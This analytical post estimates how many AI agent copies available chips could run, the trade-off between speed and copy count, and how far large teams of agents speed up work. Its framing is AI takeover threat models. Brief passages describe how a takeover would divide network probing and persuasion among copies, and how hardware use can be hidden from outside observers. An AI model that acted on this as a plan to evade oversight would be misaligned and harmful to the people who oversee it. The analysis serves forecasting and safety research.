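Epoch AI also applied the older approach to OpenAI's hardware. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, then 10^25 FLOP a day is enough to run about 100,000 brains. The post describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. The post's notes don't explain the discrepancy. The 500 is probably left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The post's summary on Epoch AI's page for Jaime Sevilla, one of its three authors, still says that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions of digital workers". A median of 50 million would fit both that summary and the factor of 500.

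The factor of 70 still overstates the difference between the two methods, because it compares 100,000 brains running day and night with 7 million workers who each work eight hours a day. The computation that runs 100,000 brains around the clock could run about 350,000 eight-hour workers, so the methods differ by a factor of about 20.

The estimates differ because GPT-5 needs much less computing power than the brain. At the human pace of 500 tokens a minute, it would use between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the figure for the brain. METR's results suggest that it needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person does for the same work, which offsets only part of this difference.

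But this comparison only applies to work that GPT-5 can finish. The brain method is meant to estimate the computing power needed for a machine that could do everything a person can. Such a machine might be much larger than GPT-5, or it might need to think for much longer about each problem. If so, the number of complete substitutes for people that those chips could run might be closer to 100,000 than to 7 million. Estimates of the brain's computation are too uncertain for this method to settle the matter.

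*GATE* (2025), an economic model of how automation might affect economic growth, separates two effects of more computing power. More computing power can increase the number of "digital worker" equivalents available for tasks that AI already does, and it can increase the share of tasks that AI is able to do. Epoch AI's 7 million is an estimate of the first quantity only, so it doesn't measure how many of the economy's jobs those digital workers would be useful for.

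### Counting agents by their memory

When agents work on long tasks, the number of sessions a set of chips can run is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. To write each new token, the chip has to read back the stored record of the whole session so far, and the longer that record is, the fewer sessions the chips can serve at an acceptable speed. A count based on FLOP assumes that arithmetic is the limit, so it can be too high for these tasks.

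Epoch AI's estimate for the chips of late 2025 ranges from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much input the model processes. It assumes about 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The chips would produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and 500 million with 128,000. If a worker-day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as in the METR tasks, the same chips and model could supply 65 to 650 million workers with 25,000 tokens of input but only 5 to 54 million with 128,000.

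The latest estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor in AI chips. The supply of this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From shipments between 2025 and 2027, Li and Bye calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiply that total by the number of agents each chip can run.

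The calculation gives 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and these would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

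This range is only fivefold, far narrower than the 750-fold interval of the year before, but Li and Bye estimate an easier quantity. They count the hours agents run and don't estimate how much an agent gets done in an hour. An agent would add the same number of hours to the total whether it finished a day's work in ten minutes or made no progress all day. The choice of model changes the result more than the fivefold range does, since switching from the best models to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by 11 to 58.

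To make the published figures easier to compare, the last column of this table converts each one to a number of people working 40 hours a week.

| Estimate | Computing power it counts | Published figure | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | One future training run, spent again over a year | 300 million nonstop copies | 1.3 billion |
| 2023 forecast for 2030 | One future training run, spent again over a year | 1.8 million years of nonstop work | 8 million |
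| Epoch AI, tokens, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers, eight hours every day | 10 million |
| Epoch AI, brain method, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 100,000 nonstop brains | About half a million |
| Milkweed | All the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 | 8 million nonstop experts | 34 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | AI chips that memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 allow | 33 to 171 million nonstop agents | 140 to 700 million |

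The 2026 figure covers the whole industry, whereas takeover scenarios usually begin inside one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. With a quarter of the chips that Li and Bye count, the three companies could run a combined 8 to 43 million frontier agents if they set none aside for training and experiments. Their share may well grow, because the leading companies have been adding chips faster than the rest of the world.

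Some of this capacity may also go unused. Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would take in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the projected chips served paying customers at today's prices. But even if the companies' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices may therefore fall a long way, or many of the agents may have no customers. Companies could still use those agents for their own research.

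These numbers go out of date quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips and software serve agents more efficiently. If OpenAI's capacity had grown 4.6-fold a year and the company had kept running GPT-5, its 7 million workers would have become 32 million by October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so the number of workers at any fixed level of skill rises much faster than the number of chips. The number running on the newest model rises more slowly, because developers tend to spend part of each saving on larger models that think for longer.

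## How do speed and number of copies trade off on the same chips?

Chips produce the most text in total when they run many slow copies together. Making the copies faster reduces their number by far more than the extra speed makes up for. In one set of measurements from 2026, making each copy ten times as fast meant running about 1/300 as many copies. One copy at ten times human speed therefore needs more chips than ten copies at human speed, although the two produce the same amount of text and a headcount of AI workers usually treats them as equal.

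### Why chips run copies in batches

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. The reading takes much longer than the multiplication. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a small example in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), with 16 layers and half a gigabyte of weights on one Nvidia A100 chip. Reading the weights takes about 330 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes 1.6. The processor is idle more than 99% of the time, so the chip's speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

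Operators get around this by batching, in which the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many copies before going on to the next. With 256 copies in Steinhardt's batch, reading the weights takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400. Each copy waits about a fifth longer for its token, but the chip produces 256 tokens in that time instead of one. A bigger batch wouldn't help much, because arithmetic is now the slower step and doubling the number of copies would roughly double the time.

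Real models gain less from batching, because the chip also has to read each copy's stored record of its session, known as a KV cache. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a formula for the shortest possible time per token when memory is the limit:

time per token = (number of copies × cache size + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

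The chapter applies this to LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model, on eight of Google's TPU chips. If each copy has a compact cache of about 1.3 gigabytes, one copy alone could run at 240 tokens a second. With 64 copies, each would run at about 59 tokens a second, and together they would produce 3,757. Each copy would run at about a quarter of its top speed, but total output would be almost 16 times as high. With the model's original cache, which is five times larger, 64 copies wouldn't fit in the chips' memory.

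### Why adding chips eventually slows a copy down

An operator can make one copy faster by spreading the weights over several chips, so that each chip has less to read. In Steinhardt's example, four A100s cut the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6. But the chips have to combine their partial results before any can start the next step, and this takes longer with more chips.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the balance between these two effects. With N chips:

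time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (N × bandwidth of one chip)

The first part is the time the chips spend exchanging results, usually four times per layer, and it grows with N. The second is the time they spend reading weights, and it shrinks as N grows. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, on Nvidia's H100 chips.

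| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 milliseconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.8 milliseconds | 162 |

The best number of chips for one copy is 26. With 100 chips, the copy runs more slowly and costs far more. The formula is rough and ignores long contexts and some fixed delays, but in 2024 the fastest provider on Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens a second, reasonably close to the formula's ceiling.

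Erdil finds that top speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Inference Economics of Language Models*, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a copy about 26% faster. Speculative decoding, a software technique, can double the speed at no extra cost. A method that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

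Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which favours a copy running alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. A single copy needs only those 49 billion for each token. Copies in a batch need different weights, and if these were selected at random, 150 copies would together need about 99% of the model.

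Even so, a lone copy runs far below the speed that the memory would allow. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, calculate that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has enough bandwidth to run one copy of GLM-5, a large open model, at 3,047 tokens a second. No conventional setup in their data exceeded 256. Most of the lost time comes from starting, stopping and synchronising thousands of small programs on the chips. TileRT, new software that replaces them with one continuously running program, reached 494 tokens a second, but it can serve only one copy per server.

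Shan and colleagues also found that, in one configuration, raising the speed of each copy from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output of each chip from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At that rate, a company running a million copies at 25 tokens a second could run only about 3,300 at 260 tokens a second on the same chips.

### The AI 2027 deployment calculation

AI 2027's compute forecast does a similar calculation for chips that don't exist yet. It assumes a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 specialised chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 5 of a chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory.

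To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and fills 11 terabytes of the remaining memory with the contexts of 440 copies. Each chip must read 16 terabytes to write one token for every copy, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together, the ten chips read 5.3 terabytes to write one token for every copy, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

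| | As many copies as possible | As fast as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Memory read for each token | 36 gigabytes | 530 gigabytes |

Each copy runs 30 times faster, but total output falls about 15-fold because only 10 copies, instead of 440, share each reading of the weights.

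Both ends of this calculation are optimistic. The figure of 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second doesn't account for the limits of the chips' processing power. Each token takes about 20 trillion operations, so that many copies would need 4 × 10^20 operations a second. The 1,000 chips have the processing power of 100,000 H100s, or about 10^20 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Four-bit arithmetic might be four times as fast, but even then the chips would have to run at full capacity all the time. At the other end, the figure of 1,350 tokens a second leaves out the time the chips spend communicating. The forecast's model has 250 layers, so with four exchanges per layer the chips would have to combine results 1,000 times for every token. Erdil's formula adds 4.3 milliseconds per token for this, which reduces the speed to about 200 tokens a second. The formula describes Nvidia hardware,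 and purpose-built chips could have much shorter delays, but they would need them to get anywhere near 1,350 tokens a second.

For early 2027, AI 2027 projects a case in between, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on about 4,000 of these chips. It treats that speed as about 20 times human thinking speed, so the copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people. The 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 assumed that humans think more slowly, at 500 tokens a minute. By that measure, the copies would match about 8 million people.

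This middle arrangement would make the company's copies five times faster than the slow arrangement does, with surprisingly little loss of output. On 4,000 chips, it would produce 69 million tokens a second, 13% less than the slow arrangement's 79 million or so. The company could do this by spreading each model over four chips and serving 300 copies on them. Making the copies another six times faster, from 230 to 1,350 tokens a second, would cut output by a factor of 13. The middle estimate is also less sensitive to communication delays, which under Erdil's formula would lower the speed from 230 to about 160 tokens a second.

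The forecast's headline figure for the end of 2027 is equivalent to 50 million people, but its detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is equivalent to about 22 million people, using the table's measure of human speed for early 2027.

### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt derived a general rule that an operator can exchange k³ copies of a model for one that runs k² times as fast, which divides total output by k. When k is 2, eight copies become one copy at four times the speed, with half the output. Each chip handles a square block of the model's weights for a batch of copies. To make the exchange, the operator divides the block's height, its width and the batch size by k, and uses more chips to cover the whole model. Each chip then has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do, but works at 1/k of its former efficiency because it spends more of its time reading memory, so it finishes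 in 1/k² of the time.

The 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 uses this rule but gets the number of copies wrong. It starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. It then sets k to 5, which raises the speed to 125 times human, and concludes that 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days. The forecast divides the number of copies by 5, but the rule divides it by k³, or 125, which leaves 14,400. Total output should fall to a fifth, but the forecast's figures raise it fivefold, from the equivalent of 9 million people at human speed to 45 million. With 14,400 copies, 360,000 years of work would take about ten weeks.

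The starting figure is also too high for the chips used in training, which could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. Under the rule, those 300,000 would become 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed, which together would still do as much thinking in a day as 300,000 people.

The rule also stops working once communication delays take up much of each step. Steinhardt says so in the 2022 post, and the figures there suggest this happens early. With the most efficient layout, a step takes 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, about 1.5 of which are delays that smaller blocks can't shorten. If k were 5, the other 3 microseconds would shrink to almost nothing, but the whole step would be less than three times as fast, instead of the 25 times expected under the rule. Epoch AI concludes that, without such delays, companies could keep quadrupling speed each time they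 doubled the cost per token. Under the rule, copies that run ten times as fast should produce about a third as much in total, but Shan and colleagues measured a fall to about a thirtieth.

### Serving speeds and prices in 2026

Companies mostly serve their best models at 50 to 80 tokens a second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 62 tokens a second for Anthropic's model in *Claude Fable 5.1* and 71 for OpenAI's in *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, both released in September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro runs at 78, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 53 for Claude Opus 5.

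| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human pace (500 tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | 120 |

The last column compares how fast copies and people produce words, which isn't the same as how fast they finish work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person for the same task. If these models do too, a copy that produces words at nine times the human pace could take anywhere from a third as long as a person to almost four times as long.

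Customers can pay for more speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $20 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reports. Anthropic also charged double for 2.5 times the speed with Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes the company as saying that this was three times cheaper than fast mode on earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast lists prices per million output tokens of $100 for fast service, $50 for standard service and $25 for work that can wait.

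Customers don't always get the advertised speed. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* shows a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic, only 18% above the 71 that Artificial Analysis measured for the standard service, though the two companies measure under different conditions. Prices are also a poor guide to how much output a company gives up for speed, because it may be charging customers in a hurry a higher profit margin.

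Much higher speeds need different hardware. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory that has more than 2,000 times the bandwidth of a B200's. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that Spark, a smaller coding model, ran at over 1,000 tokens a second on these chips. By August, OpenAI was offering the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times its standard speed, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). OpenAI's own researchers often run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, but with this mode they expect to fit several rounds into a working day. Only a small group of customers has access so far, and OpenAI says it will admit more as capacity grows.

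A company that buys specialised chips fixes the share of its capacity that can run very fast copies, and changing that share means months of moving hardware. Shan and colleagues point out that an operator can switch ordinary GPUs between slow and fast service in software, hour by hour. The same cluster could run a large, slow workforce in the morning and a small, fast one in the afternoon, so an outsider who knew exactly how many GPUs a company had still couldn't tell which of the two it was running.

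## How much more can many copies do than one?

Many copies' combined output depends on how well their work divides, as well as on their throughput. On a joint project, some copies have to wait for others, and some repeat others' work. In one set of experiments with equal budgets, small teams performed between 70% worse and 81% better than a single agent. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

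### Amdahl's law

Suppose that N copies can divide a share p of a job among themselves, while the rest has to happen one step at a time. Together they finish sooner than one copy by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

The part of a task that can't be divided among copies limits how much they can speed it up, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If 95% of the work can be divided, ten copies finish about 7 times as fast as one, 100 copies about 17 times and 1,000 copies 19.6 times. No number of copies can finish more than 20 times as fast, because the other 5% still takes a twentieth of the original time.

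The way a team is organised can add to the indivisible part of the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends out several subagents to search the web and waits for all of them before taking its next step, so one slow search can hold up the whole system.

The same formula applies to serial speed if p is the share of the time spent thinking and N is how many times faster the copies think. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even extremely fast copies can't quite halve the total. Copies that think 50 times as fast as a person could finish in a twentieth of the time only if waiting for experiments, people or slower machines took up no more than about 3% of the time a human team would need.

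In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern imagines a room in which time passes faster than outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because Amdahl's law limits what a scientist could do there. Gwern thinks an AI could use extra speed much better, since most of the room's drawbacks for people either don't apply to a program or can be fixed.

A takeover would involve both kinds of work. Looking for weaknesses in 100,000 company networks divides almost perfectly among copies, and so does talking to 100,000 people. Training a better model is harder to divide, because researchers have to wait for the results of one training run to decide what to try next, and building a factory involves even more waiting.

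### The parallelisation penalty

Amdahl's law describes one job of a fixed size. Research is more open-ended. There is usually something else for another researcher to try, although each addition to a large group tends to achieve less than the earlier ones did. Economists who study growth often represent this with a parallelisation penalty, λ:

research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double output, because some duplicate their colleagues' discoveries and all of them spend time keeping up with each other's work. Output has no ceiling, but the gain from each additional researcher can become very small.

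| Number of copies, compared with one | Gain under Amdahl's law, p = 0.95 | Gain with λ = 0.7 | Gain with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 17 | 25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 16,000 | 250 |

Nobody knows which value of λ would apply to AI researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland assumed roughly 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* wrote that 0.4 was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and attributed it to studies of software engineering.

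Speed avoids this penalty, since one researcher who thinks 50 times faster has no extra colleagues whose work might overlap. With λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as making the existing ones five times faster. In the measurements by Shan and colleagues, however, making copies ten times as fast meant running about 1/300 as many on the same chips. If research output is proportional to speed multiplied by the number of copies to the power λ, that trade increases output only when λ is below about 0.4. The milder trade in AI 2027's projections, with copies five times as fast and about a sixth as many, increases output whenever λ is below about 0.9. A company doing research would therefore probably choose moderately fast copies, while one answering unrelated customer questions would do better with slow ones.

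Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others have used models of this kind to study whether AI research done by AIs would speed itself up. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies to look for further improvements, but those improvements get harder to find. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that each doubling of A makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If the number of copies grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller, so a parallelisation penalty harsh enough to push λ below β would prevent a runaway acceleration.

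### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the gain from automating AI research by first imagining the opposite change. They compare three fictional companies with the same total computing power (10 million H100s running for a year) but very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
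| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's leading companies | A normal mixture | All comparable to the world's 100 best |
| H100s during that time | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a leading company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents one whose researchers are AIs running at 50 times human speed, which do 50 years of thinking in a calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large in speed as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and much larger in numbers, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. AI 2027 assumed a factor of 50 for Agent-4, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed.

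The thought experiment is aimed at people who think a shortage of chips for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of automation. AutomatedCorp has one H100 per researcher, while NormalCorp has 2,500 per researcher. If the chip shortage matters that much, SlowCorp should do nearly as well as NormalCorp despite its severe shortage of time and talent, which most people find hard to believe.

But SlowCorp may look hopeless because its research methods don't suit its resources. One commenter points out that it has 625,000 H100s per researcher and wouldn't know what to do with them, because today's methods developed around a very different ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been scarce, SlowCorp would have automated much more of its work. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is hard to say how much slower.

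Another objection, from a discussion below the post, is that progress depends on experiments with models close to the largest in existence, and AutomatedCorp couldn't run many more of those than NormalCorp. Researchers limited to models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, might never have discovered how to train a model to reason. The reply is that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. That model might use a thousandth of the training computation, which, by the reply's estimate, is equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

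Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AIs think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. One commenter doubts this, because 1,000 automated research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and prefers a factor of 10 to a factor of 20. Both numbers come from intuition about companies that have never existed. Greenblatt and Lifland's argument is a reason to be less certain that automation would barely speed up research, but it can't give a reliable multiplier.

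### Small teams with equal budgets

Experiments on real teams of agents are much smaller. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other, and a hybrid team had both a leader and some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget, so the members of a team had to split the budget between them.

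| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
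| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The financial tasks divided easily because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

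Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually made things worse once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test they checked it on. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the threshold a practical guide, not a universal law.

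Numbers could still add to the danger as models improve, because whether a model passes the 45% threshold depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model. A model that outgrows one set of tasks can move on to a harder set, where it again succeeds less than 45% of the time. The experiment also used a small budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas GPT-5 used at least 100,000 on METR's hour-long software tasks. The agents had to divide that fixed budget, but in a takeover scenario, a developer with spare chips can give every new copy a full budget of its own.

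Kim and Liu (2026) write in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the study, that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold. That figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is easy to misread as the rise in the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 10 to 30%.

A team can also do worse for reasons unrelated to its size. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent served customers better than a team at every level of model capability tested. But the team's planner never saw the tool descriptions, and when it ordered a change to records, the agent that used the tools carried out the order as issued only 25% of the time. The customers also revealed what they wanted one message at a time, so the planner couldn't divide the work in advance.

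Most of these teams had four agents or fewer. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine with two Google models and found that the weaker model did best with seven, while the stronger one stopped benefiting from more agents at a smaller team size. The number of turns the agents took grew faster than team size, roughly as its 1.7th power. A very large population can't work as one discussion, so it would need to split into groups that work mostly independently.

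### Teams with more to spend

Anthropic tested a team of AI agents that could use more computation than a single agent. The team, with Claude Opus 4 leading subagents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team divided up the companies and found the answers.

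A typical agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, so the 90% gain took almost four times as many tokens. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Cooperation may have contributed little except a way to use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that a single agent has trouble making good use of so many tokens in one long session, so cooperation is still useful to a company with a lot of chips.

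In a longer test in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The agents had no leader. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and started again. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most standard test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed with it.

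At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files in each test, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. The agents could then find different bugs in different files. The share of the work that could be done in parallel, Amdahl's p, had fallen close to zero, and a person raised it again by redesigning the test.

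The project also shows that a faster model can save little time when it has to wait for software to run. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, which would take one agent 32 days at about 50 tokens a second. But 16 agents working nonstop for two weeks had 224 days between them. They may have stopped at times, but compiling and running tests probably took much of the remaining time. If writing took only a seventh of the time, a model that wrote ten times as fast would have finished the project 13% sooner.

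### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Much larger teams of agents worked on mathematics later in 2026. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down at a point called a singularity. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

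OpenAI first set its agents to work on several Millennium problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes and gave them a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations. According to OpenAI, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, according to company figures quoted by Willison, which is about 500 years of nonstop thinking at the human pace of 500 tokens a minute. A single agent running at GPT-6 Astra's standard speed would have needed almost 60 years to produce that many tokens.

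The agents didn't all talk to one another. OpenAI's researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one researcher compares this role to a bumble bee's. People did some of the coordination, so it is unclear how well the groups would have managed without them.

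This is strong evidence that a very large team can solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but weaker evidence about how many agents the problem needed. Most of the tokens presumably went into approaches that failed, and it would take a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents to tell whether a smaller team would have needed ten times as long or succeeded almost as quickly. OpenAI also switched to a further trained version of its model during the project, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the model's quality from that of the number of agents.

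Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, raises the same difficulty. *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased Claude model split the problem among 60 subagents, which tried 650 ideas in about a day and a half. They failed to prove the hypothesis, though Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes real progress on a related problem. The subagents used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

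Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, proved the hypothesis itself in November, working with Claude. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The summer's failure therefore didn't mean the problem was beyond AI. But more computation, a better model or Alpöge's own ideas could each explain why the later attempt succeeded.

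### Why copies make the same mistakes

A group can often correct its members' errors, because different people tend to be wrong about different things. Suppose 11 people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right 92% of the time, and with 101 people it will almost never be wrong. But if all the voters are wrong about the same 30% of questions, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many people vote.

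Copies of one model are closer to this second case than a group of people would be, because they share the same weights and therefore any false belief or habit of overlooking some kind of bug that those weights contain. Their answers still vary, because the software usually picks each token partly at random and copies may have seen different things in their sessions.

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Averaging the estimates of N equally reliable copies is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

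1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

This has the same form as Amdahl's formula, with the correlation ρ in place of the share of the work that can't be divided. If ρ is only 0.05, a million copies are worth no more than 20 independent judges.

Voting does help, so the correlation isn't complete. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviews nine studies of teams. In one, by Choi and colleagues, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and a vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time. Agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, less often than the vote, which involved no discussion. Across the nine studies, teams that communicated scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single agents that could take several samples or had a matched budget.

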